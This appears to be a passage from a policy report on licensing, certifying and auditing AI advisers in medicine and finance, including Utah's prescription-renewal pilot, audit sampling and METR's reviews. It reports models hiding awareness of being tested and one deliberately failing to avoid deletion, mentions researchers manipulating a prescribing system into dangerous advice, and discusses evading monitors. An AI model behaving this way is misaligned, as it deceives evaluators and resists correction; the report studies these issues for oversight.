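Much of the models' knowledge never reached the users' answers. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message lacked necessary information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain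 in very similar words, the assistant told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither of the usual tests, licensing questions and simulated patients, would have predicted this. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions from medical licensing examinations, and the models mostly scored above the human pass mark of about 60%. In several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20%. Simulated patients are a cheap way to test a conversation, but how often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

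The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with far stronger ones. Newer models may be better at questioning users and giving one clear recommendation. The participants were also acting, and someone in real pain might describe it more or less fully. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between the knowledge in the model and what the user learns from it. The result about testing is less likely to go out of date. Models that did nothing for their users would have passed an exam of medical knowledge, and a regulator would have needed tests with human participants to discover that they didn't help.

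Evidence on legal advice is thinner. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 288 people in total. Participants who did not know who had written the legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. In a separate experiment, people could tell the two apart better than chance. The experiments did not test whether acting on the advice would have gone well, but they suggest that people would readily act on bad legal advice from a model.

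Some results are more encouraging, such as the gain in accuracy in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Its tasks were short and self-contained, whereas Bean's participants had to work out which symptoms to report, which may explain part of the difference. A chatbot about HPV vaccination raised people's intention to get vaccinated, but the effect faded and the chatbot did no better than standard public-health materials, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

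### When a model suspects a test

How a model behaves during a test can be a poor guide to how it behaves afterwards if the model recognizes that it is probably being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

Recent models can often tell when they are being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. In December 2026 the institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure might differ for a test of medical advice.

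Suppose that a model is careful in 99% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 80% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations, its score will be

0.96 × 99% + 0.04 × 80% = 98.2%

If it suspects a test in only 10% of its conversations with real users, the share of them who get careful advice will be

0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 80% = 81.9%

The 99%, 80% and 10% are invented, and a model that considers that it may be in a test does not necessarily act on that thought. But a tester who sees a score of 98.2% cannot rule out such a gap. Only 40 of every 1,000 test conversations show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, and if the model rarely mentions its suspicions, the tester does not know which 40.

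A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines some tests more than others. Noticing a test doesn't help a model name the right drug, so a high score for knowledge still proves that it has the knowledge. Diligence and candour are easier to fake. A model that suspects a test might ask an extra question about the patient's kidneys, or mention a commission that it would otherwise have left out. Awareness can also lower a score. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

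The institute, known as the UK AISI, advises caution in interpreting its own results, partly for this reason. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings, which is a matter for auditing. A certifier without that access can still watch the model work for real clients, as senior doctors watch a new colleague. The model may still treat the work as a test, but the certifier at least sees the service that clients receive.

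### A licence for clinical AI

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest proposal to license AI models as if they were clinicians, and it includes supervised work of this kind. It starts from how the United States now regulates medical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, most of them for one narrow task, such as flagging suspicious spots on a lung scan.

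*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) explains why general-purpose models fit badly into the FDA's system for reviewing medical devices. The FDA reviews a device once, but developers update models frequently. It approves a device for a stated use, but the same model can read scans, adjust doses and counsel patients, and nobody can list every use beforehand. It also holds one manufacturer responsible, but one company may have built the model, another adapted it and a third connected it to other software.

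Doctors also change over time, do many different things and work in other people's institutions, and licensing copes with that. Bressman and colleagues would adapt it in six steps, which Penn LDI lists beside their human equivalents:

1. The developer applies for a licence for the base model and names the tasks it is meant to perform. The model takes the equivalent of national board examinations in those tasks.
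2. The model then works under supervision in an accredited health system, as a newly qualified doctor does in a residency.
3. The licence defines a scope of practice: which functions the model may perform, for which patients, and with how much autonomy. A nurse practitioner's permission to practise has similar limits.
4. Each hospital decides which of the licensed functions it will allow on its own premises. It monitors the results and can switch the model off.
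5. Every year the model repeats updated tests, and a board reviews reports on how its patients have fared.
6. A disciplinary board handles complaints. It can put a model on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it publishes its decisions in a database.

Legal responsibility would move from the supervising clinician and the hospital to the developer as the model gained autonomy. Ideally, a new federal board would oversee everything. Without one, the FDA could do the initial assessment, so developers wouldn't have to apply in all fifty states, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

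The second step addresses much of the problem Bean and colleagues found, because a residency would have the model work with people who leave out information. The fourth step is there because the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. Alon Bergman, Ezekiel Emanuel and Robert Wachter have endorsed the approach, particularly for systems that plan and carry out tasks without supervision.

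In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with the article, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call it a "clever thought experiment". They expect that a central regulator would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before anyone used it, and are unsure that medical boards could acquire the expertise. The boards' record with human doctors adds to that doubt, since boards that are slow to suspend a doctor may be no quicker to suspend a product that thousands of patients use.

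It is also unclear what would hold the licence. A doctor remains the same person from year to year, but a developer may replace a model several times between annual tests. Requiring a new residency for every update would make patients wait months for corrections, while never requiring one would soon leave them with a model that nobody had licensed. A sensible compromise would be to repeat the written tests at every update, which costs little with software, and to require new supervised practice only after large changes, though somebody would have to decide which changes count as large.

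The proposal is weakest for people who ask a general-purpose assistant about a symptom at home. No hospital committee has vetted the product and no clinician supervises it, so the fourth step is missing and the second has no obvious equivalent. Requiring a licence for any answer about health would deprive many people of useful information, but limiting the requirement to products sold as medical would leave most of today's medical questions to unlicensed assistants.

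Other critics fear that licensing would be too strict. The Cicero Institute, a policy advocacy group, has drafted a rival law, the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), which would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what medical AI may do. The requirement is meant to stop doctors from using safety as a pretext to keep out competition. The concern is reasonable, because members of the regulated profession control nearly all American licensing boards. But a supermajority requirement would obstruct well-founded restrictions as much as self-serving ones. A board with more lay members and technical experts would address the conflict of interest more directly.

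### Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah went beyond proposals and began a twelve-month pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient in Utah picks a medicine from a list of about 190, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, answers some questions and pays $4. The system may not prescribe anything new, change a treatment or handle addictive drugs.

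Supervision is meant to decrease in three phases. Doctronic's own doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 after it goes out. The system then works alone and calls in a clinician only when its rules require it. Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review would then happen only occasionally.

Doctronic has a contract with Utah instead of a licence. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as it keeps to the agreement, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with the company requires monthly reports on how many requests the system accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI and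 how to complain to the state. It may not sell their data or use it for advertising, even in anonymous form. The state can end the arrangement at any time for any reason, a power that medical boards do not have over doctors.

The contract supplies conduct rules, a complaints office and a severe sanction, but there was no independent examination. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Utah officials were impressed by a study the company had released in July 2025. In that study, the system reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care cases and chose a compatible treatment plan in 99%. Diagnosing and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months.

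Doctors were also largely absent from the oversight. Perrone's Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes a supervising board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In April 2026 it wrote to the state to object (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), and *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports that it wanted the pilot suspended. A month earlier, security researchers had tricked the system behind the service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The state replied that the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. That may well be right, since few patients would try to manipulate their own prescription service, though some people seeking drugs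 would.

The results so far are modest. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. The company publicly puts the figure at 97% and says there have been no adverse events. From January to September patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were completed, they make up more than 2% of completed renewals.

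Agreement with doctors is a limited measure of competence. Doctronic's doctors work for the company and may be inclined to approve a recommendation already in front of them. The system and the doctors can also agree because both lack the same information. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed. Some drugs on the list, including levothyroxine for the thyroid, are safe only with regular blood tests. In a JAMA Internal Medicine article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether to make access to patients' records a condition of the pilot. It weighed the benefits against how little information doctors often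 have when they renew a prescription, which is a fair comparison if the aim is to match present practice.

The first phase is also too small to detect rare errors. If reviewers examine n cases and find no serious mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 250 cases that is 1.2%, or 12,000 serious mistakes in a million renewals. The second phase's 1,000 cases would lower the limit to 0.3%, provided the reviewers notice every mistake. Whether either figure is acceptable depends on how often doctors make serious mistakes with the same renewals, which a count of agreements does not measure.

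The pilot has produced hardly any evidence about autonomous practice, because doctors were still reviewing every refill in July, yet people on both sides often discuss it as if it had. Deseret News (2026) reports that the system must refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes, or 2,250 in total, before it leaves the first phase. It completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. If only completed renewals count, the first phase will take almost three years at that pace.

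Utah has nevertheless widened the experiment. It has approved another company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. In October 2026 it authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). It also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which corrects one of the experiment's original faults. Mello, a law professor at Stanford, considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low-risk but warns that approving one use tends to lead quickly to others.

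The pilot superficially resembles Bressman's proposal, but he criticised it in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) as a flawed way to regulate. He told the Associated Press that the state was in effect "giving something that is not human a medical license". His own scheme would have put the tests and the accredited supervision first. Still, patients who cannot get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure tablets, which is also dangerous. A slow, supervised trial is a reasonable way to find out which risk is greater, if independent doctors check the results before the supervision ends.

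### What existing certificates cover

Companies that want to demonstrate care can already get certified. The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An assessor checks whether the company has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and effects, keeps records and corrects problems. The standard sets no minimum quality for a model's answers. A company could hold the certificate and sell an assistant that gives poor medical advice, as long as it had a proper procedure for detecting such advice.

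AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, comes closer to assessing the model's conduct. It combines a review of the applicant's safeguards with repeated technical tests that check, for example, whether the AI agent leaks data, makes things up or can be manipulated into harmful actions. The underwriting company also arranges insurance for certified agents, so it has a reason to care whether the tests predict losses. But the standard covers agents of every kind, and passing it does not show that a particular agent understands tax law or drug interactions.

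URAC, an American accreditation body, began accrediting developers and users of health-care AI in 2025. That year the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, jointly published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The accreditation and the guidance both deal mainly with governance, such as who approves a tool and who monitors it afterwards.

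| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Company's process or model's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Responsibilities, risk assessment, records, correction of problems | Process |
| AIUC-1 | Company safeguards, and technical tests of the agent | Both, but not professional knowledge |
| URAC and Joint Commission schemes | How health-care organisations choose, oversee and monitor AI | Mainly process |
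| Bressman and colleagues' proposed licence | Examination results, supervised work, patients' outcomes | Mainly conduct |

Certificates of process are useful because a company's habit of testing before release carries over to every version of a model. A test of conduct describes only one version, and the next update may make it obsolete. Professional regulation also relies on both kinds of evidence, since a hospital needs accreditation and its surgeons need licences. But buyers may mistake a certificate of process for evidence of conduct. A patient who sees a badge on a medical app will probably assume that someone has checked the advice. None of the certificates in use justifies that assumption, and their value also depends on who pays the assessor.

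### Chatbots that pose as professionals

A false claim to be a doctor misleads users more directly than a badge does, and several American states have legislated against it. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's existing ban on falsely claiming a health-care licence to companies that develop or deploy AI. Their advertising and products may not use titles or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing the advice. The boards that license health professionals can enforce the ban. A product that markets itself as an "AI doctor", as Bressman says Doctronic does, would test how far the law reaches, because the phrase uses a professional title but also indicates that the provider is not a person.

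In 2025, Nevada barred AI providers from presenting their systems as able to provide professional mental health care. Illinois went further that year by allowing only licensed professionals to provide therapy or claim to provide it. These professionals may use AI for administration and support, but not to make therapeutic decisions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

Rules about titles are comparatively easy to enforce. An investigator can ask a chatbot whether it is a licensed therapist and keep the answer as evidence, without having to judge the quality of its advice. The rules also remove a title that leads users to trust the assistant without giving them good reason to. But they do nothing to make the assistant competent. An assistant that truthfully describes itself as software can still wrongly tell a user to lie down in a dark room, and users who have heard the disclaimer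 many times may follow the advice anyway.

Restricting the activity avoids that problem but creates others. Someone has to distinguish therapy from a sympathetic conversation about a divorce, and a general-purpose assistant may move from one to the other within a few messages. A New York Senate bill introduced in 2025, S7263, tried to draw the line using existing law. It would have made a chatbot's operator liable for any substantive advice in medicine, law and other licensed professions that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give, even if a notice told users they were talking to a machine. Such a rule would protect people who can afford a professional from a worse substitute. But people who can't afford one often have no other source of advice, and a ban helps them only if the assistant's advice is worse than none.

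Congress has considered the opposite approach. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, cited by Bressman and colleagues, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without a human signature. American lawmakers have made both proposals before anyone has tested a current model on enough real patients to know whether it is safer to forbid AI models to practise or to let them practise alone.

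## Auditing: what outsiders can see and who pays them

A certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer retrains the model or the deployer rewrites its instructions. In an audit, an outsider examines the assistant repeatedly and can also inspect logs of real conversations, what the developer rewarded in training, and the company's internal records.

Benthall and Shekman propose a sequence of questions for auditing an AI system whose operator has fiduciary duties. The auditor first asks in what setting the system works, whom it must serve, and what those people's best interests are. Only then can the auditor judge whether the system's objective matches those interests (their test of loyalty) and whether its design follows good practice in the field (their test of care). The early questions are partly legal, and they can settle a case quickly. If a bank's design documents define a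 good answer from its AI debt adviser as one that sells a loan, the auditor has found a conflict of interest without testing any of the system's answers.

### Conversations on record

Most consultations with doctors and lawyers leave only the professional's notes and two people's memories. An assistant's conversations are text, so a company can store all of them and an auditor can draw a random sample. Professional discipline usually begins only after a client recognises a breach and complains, but an auditor can look for breaches in the sample without waiting for a complaint. Because the sample consists of conversations with real users, it also matters much less whether the model can recognise tests.

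Auditors can also use logs to detect steering that no single conversation would reveal. If a deployer signed a referral agreement with a lender on 1 March, an auditor can compare how often the assistant recommended that lender in February and in March. A jump would give the auditor reason to investigate, but it would not prove steering, since the lender might have cut its rates at the same time.

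Audits reduce privacy because a stranger reads some users' conversations about illness or debt. A court can also demand the auditor's copies, or a thief can steal them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported two attacks on its systems that year. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but an auditor holding a million medical conversations would be a more tempting target.

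Auditors can reduce the exposure of users' conversations by reading them only on the company's premises or inside a sealed computing environment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, though only with small systems that were not in public use. It also suggests having AI summarise material too sensitive to share directly. Removing names gives limited protection, because a rare disease and a home town may be enough to identify someone. A deployer could instead ask users for permission, but if people with embarrassing problems tend to refuse, the sample will underrepresent the conversations in which bad advice does the most harm.

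### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that an auditor reads n conversations, drawn independently and at random, and finds no breach. If the true share of conversations containing a breach is r, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − r)ⁿ

With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any r that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for a small r gives

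r ≈ 3/n

This rule limited what could be learned from Doctronic's first 250 reviewed prescriptions. After 3,000 conversations without a breach, the breach rate could still be 1 in 1,000, so an assistant that holds a million conversations a day might be misleading 1,000 people daily.

An auditor needs a very large sample to check for rare breaches. To bring the upper limit on the breach rate down to 1 in 100,000, the auditor would have to read 300,000 conversations, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Another AI model could do the reading, but it might miss the same problems the first model misses.

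The formula also holds only if the auditor recognises every breach, but a biased recommendation often looks like a reasonable one. If the auditor recognises only a share s of the breaches in the sample, the limit rises to 3/(n × s). If the auditor checks 3,000 conversations and recognises one breach in five, a clean result is compatible with a breach rate as high as 1 in 200.

Random sampling is also inefficient when breaches are concentrated. Suppose one conversation in 500 is about consolidating debts, and the assistant misleads half of those users to earn a referral fee. The overall breach rate is then 1 in 1,000. A random sample of 3,000 conversations will contain about six on the subject, and has a 5% chance of including no breach. An auditor who has seen the referral contract can go straight to the debt conversations. If the auditor reads ten of them at random, and can recognise the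 problem when it appears, the chance of missing it is only about one in a thousand. Access to the company's contracts can therefore be more useful than thousands of extra conversations.

### Levels of access

How much an auditor can establish depends on what the company lets the auditor see:

- With ordinary public use of the product, a consumer group or journalist can catch an assistant giving bad advice. They cannot see the deployer's instructions, and the conversations are ones they invented.
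- With special access to several versions of the model, testers can switch safeguards on and off and learn which of them make a difference.
- With the deployer's instructions, contracts and logs, an auditor can check whether payments go along with changes in the advice.
- With the developer's training records and the model's internal workings, an auditor can find out whether training rewarded engagement, and look for signs that the model was deliberately misleading its testers.
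- With internal documents and interviews, an auditor can learn whether staff follow the written procedures, who approved a release, and whether anyone had raised concerns.

When a bank builds an assistant on another company's model, the bank has to provide the third kind of access and the model's developer has to provide the fourth. An audit of only one of them will leave a gap.

Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part but is wrong about the whole. A developer may run many versions of a model at once, some with weaker safeguards than the best-known version. Even the version the auditor examined can behave differently after the company connects a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions,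 and to attach conditions to each finding so that the finding lapses when something important changes.

They propose four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to versions of one system, some documents and the company's own statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
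| 2, moderate | At least several months, with samples of training and test logs, incident records and interviews across the company | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models, records and relevant communications, and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
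| 4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. They roughly estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either of the top two levels several million a year. A leading developer can easily afford this, but a small firm that sells a tenancy adviser can't, so deployers would need something much cheaper, perhaps a standard check of contracts and logs.

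Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would probably get work from its recommendations. Its levels are still useful, partly because the paper says openly what the cheaper audits miss. At the first two levels, an auditor can find mistakes and sloppiness but has much less chance of finding fraud. This is a serious limitation for the duty of loyalty, because a company that takes secret commissions has a reason to hide the contracts, and an auditor who accepts the company's own list of contracts will not find them.

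At the third level, Brundage and colleagues would also require that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. A study of factories provides unusually good evidence for this idea.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, any industrial plant in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily has had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

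*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although the required measurements alone cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and made four changes:

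1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant by lot.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the rechecks earned more.

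Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took surprise measurements at plants under the old system. For one air pollutant, suspended particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants just under the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention, but only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

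Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

In the first year, 9 of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and in the second year 15 of the 34 did. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firms told the truth more often when the plant could not choose or pay them. So the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the new system.

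The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without rechecks would leave auditors free to take bribes, and rechecks alone would leave them with a reason to build a reputation for leniency. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

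More frequent inspection achieved less. In a second experiment, described in a summary report by Duflo and colleagues, extra government inspectors doubled visits from about two to four a year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary analysis. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

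### What would carry over to AI

A regulator could copy the payment system directly. AI companies would pay into a common pool, perhaps in proportion to their number of users, and the regulator would assign the auditors and set their fees. Rechecking would be easier than in Gujarat because a second team could read the same conversations the auditor read. In Gujarat, the engineers had to travel to the plant, and its pollution might have changed since the auditor's visit.

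The main difficulty would be measurement. Competent engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney, but two honest lawyers may disagree about whether an assistant's advice on a lease was careless. Paying auditors for agreeing with the recheck might then encourage them to guess what the second team will think. It would be safer to reward accuracy only on matters of fact, such as whether the assistant disclosed a commission.

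A regulator could also plant invented conversations containing serious errors in the sample and count how many the auditor reports. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme of this kind, in which someone secretly changes a condition to see whether the monitor reports the change. They treat rechecks as a substitute for it. In AI audits, planted errors would also give an estimate of s, the share of breaches that an auditor recognises, at least for the kinds of error the regulator thought to plant.

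Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, whereas very few organisations can examine the training of a leading AI model. If auditors were drawn by lottery from only three such organisations, the companies would still know each of them well. Auditing deployers takes less specialised knowledge, so random assignment should work better there. Plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them at least once in the year before the experiment. An honest audit of an AI company would change little if nobody acted on it.

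### Financial auditing after Enron

Financial auditing went through a less radical reform. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Andersen also earned large consulting fees from Enron, which gave it another reason not to upset the client.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. As Duflo and colleagues summarise it, the act put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who may audit, investigates them and can fine them. It also restricted what other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the SEC recommended going further and making companies change auditors regularly, but the act did not require this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

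Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform before their experiment that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Financial auditors can at least check a company's figures against agreed accounting rules, and AI auditing largely lacks an equivalent. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies on the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims about that risk and researchers have no settled method of measuring it. Advice should be easier to audit, because professions already have standards for much of it and auditors can check contracts for commissions.

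### METR's assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI

The deepest outside examinations of AI companies so far have looked at catastrophic risks and the pace of research, not the quality of advice, but they show what access companies will grant and on what terms.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

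From 12 August to 29 October, METR carried out its largest assessment, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with staff. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

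Anthropic could also redact anything non-public from the report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could publish this conclusion freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but cannot check it. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

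The access revealed something outsiders could not have learned from published documents. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

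METR has also published unfavourable findings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was poor evidence of overall risk.

An auditor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it in other ways. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admits that it needs good relationships with companies and that this affected its decisions. It let participants make a "silent exit" from the exercise, and it objected to redactions only when the case for objecting was fairly strong. Some interesting supporting details were removed from the report without any note to readers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any power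 it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and he thinks accountants with such ties would have to step aside.

Gyges is right that being able to decline to invite an auditor back gives a company some of the influence that a plant in Gujarat had by paying its auditor. But METR's unfavourable reviews count against the idea that it writes what companies want, and without its access, the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report would probably have stayed private.

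OpenAI allowed a shorter exercise, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in July and August examining the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misconduct. Rein and Kaufman (2026) say in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that they had access to the company's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several gaps in the monitoring. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, and the public got a summary. OpenAI has since said that it fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products. METR has not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), whereas under the Gujarat system someone would have gone back to check.

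METR's autumn work at Anthropic resembles the second level of assurance in the access it involved. But it covered a single question, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Nobody has published a comparably deep examination of how an AI company's assistant treats patients or borrowers.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires audits of software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions, but it leaves companies to decide whether it applies to them. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, and compares these rates.

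In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs did not influence decisions enough for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell these employers from those that disobeyed.

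The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

AI assistants would be easier to cover, because regulators can see any product that offers the public medical or financial advice. A law could require each deployer to register such a product and publish the date of its last audit, so that a missing audit would be obvious. The test in Local Law 144 is much simpler than an audit for loyalty or care would be, because it compares selection rates, which an auditor can calculate without judging whether any applicant deserved the job.

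### Who checks the auditors

Local Law 144 requires the auditor to be independent of the software's maker and the employer, but the employer can choose the auditor, who does not need a licence. METR does not need a licence for its work either. National accreditation bodies can use a companion standard from 2025 to check the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, but those firms mostly assess management procedures.

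For audits of the most capable AI systems, Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that Congress created after Enron. This overseer would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait for a period before moving between auditing and the AI industry. AI companies now largely negotiate these matters contract by contract, and the public rarely sees the terms.

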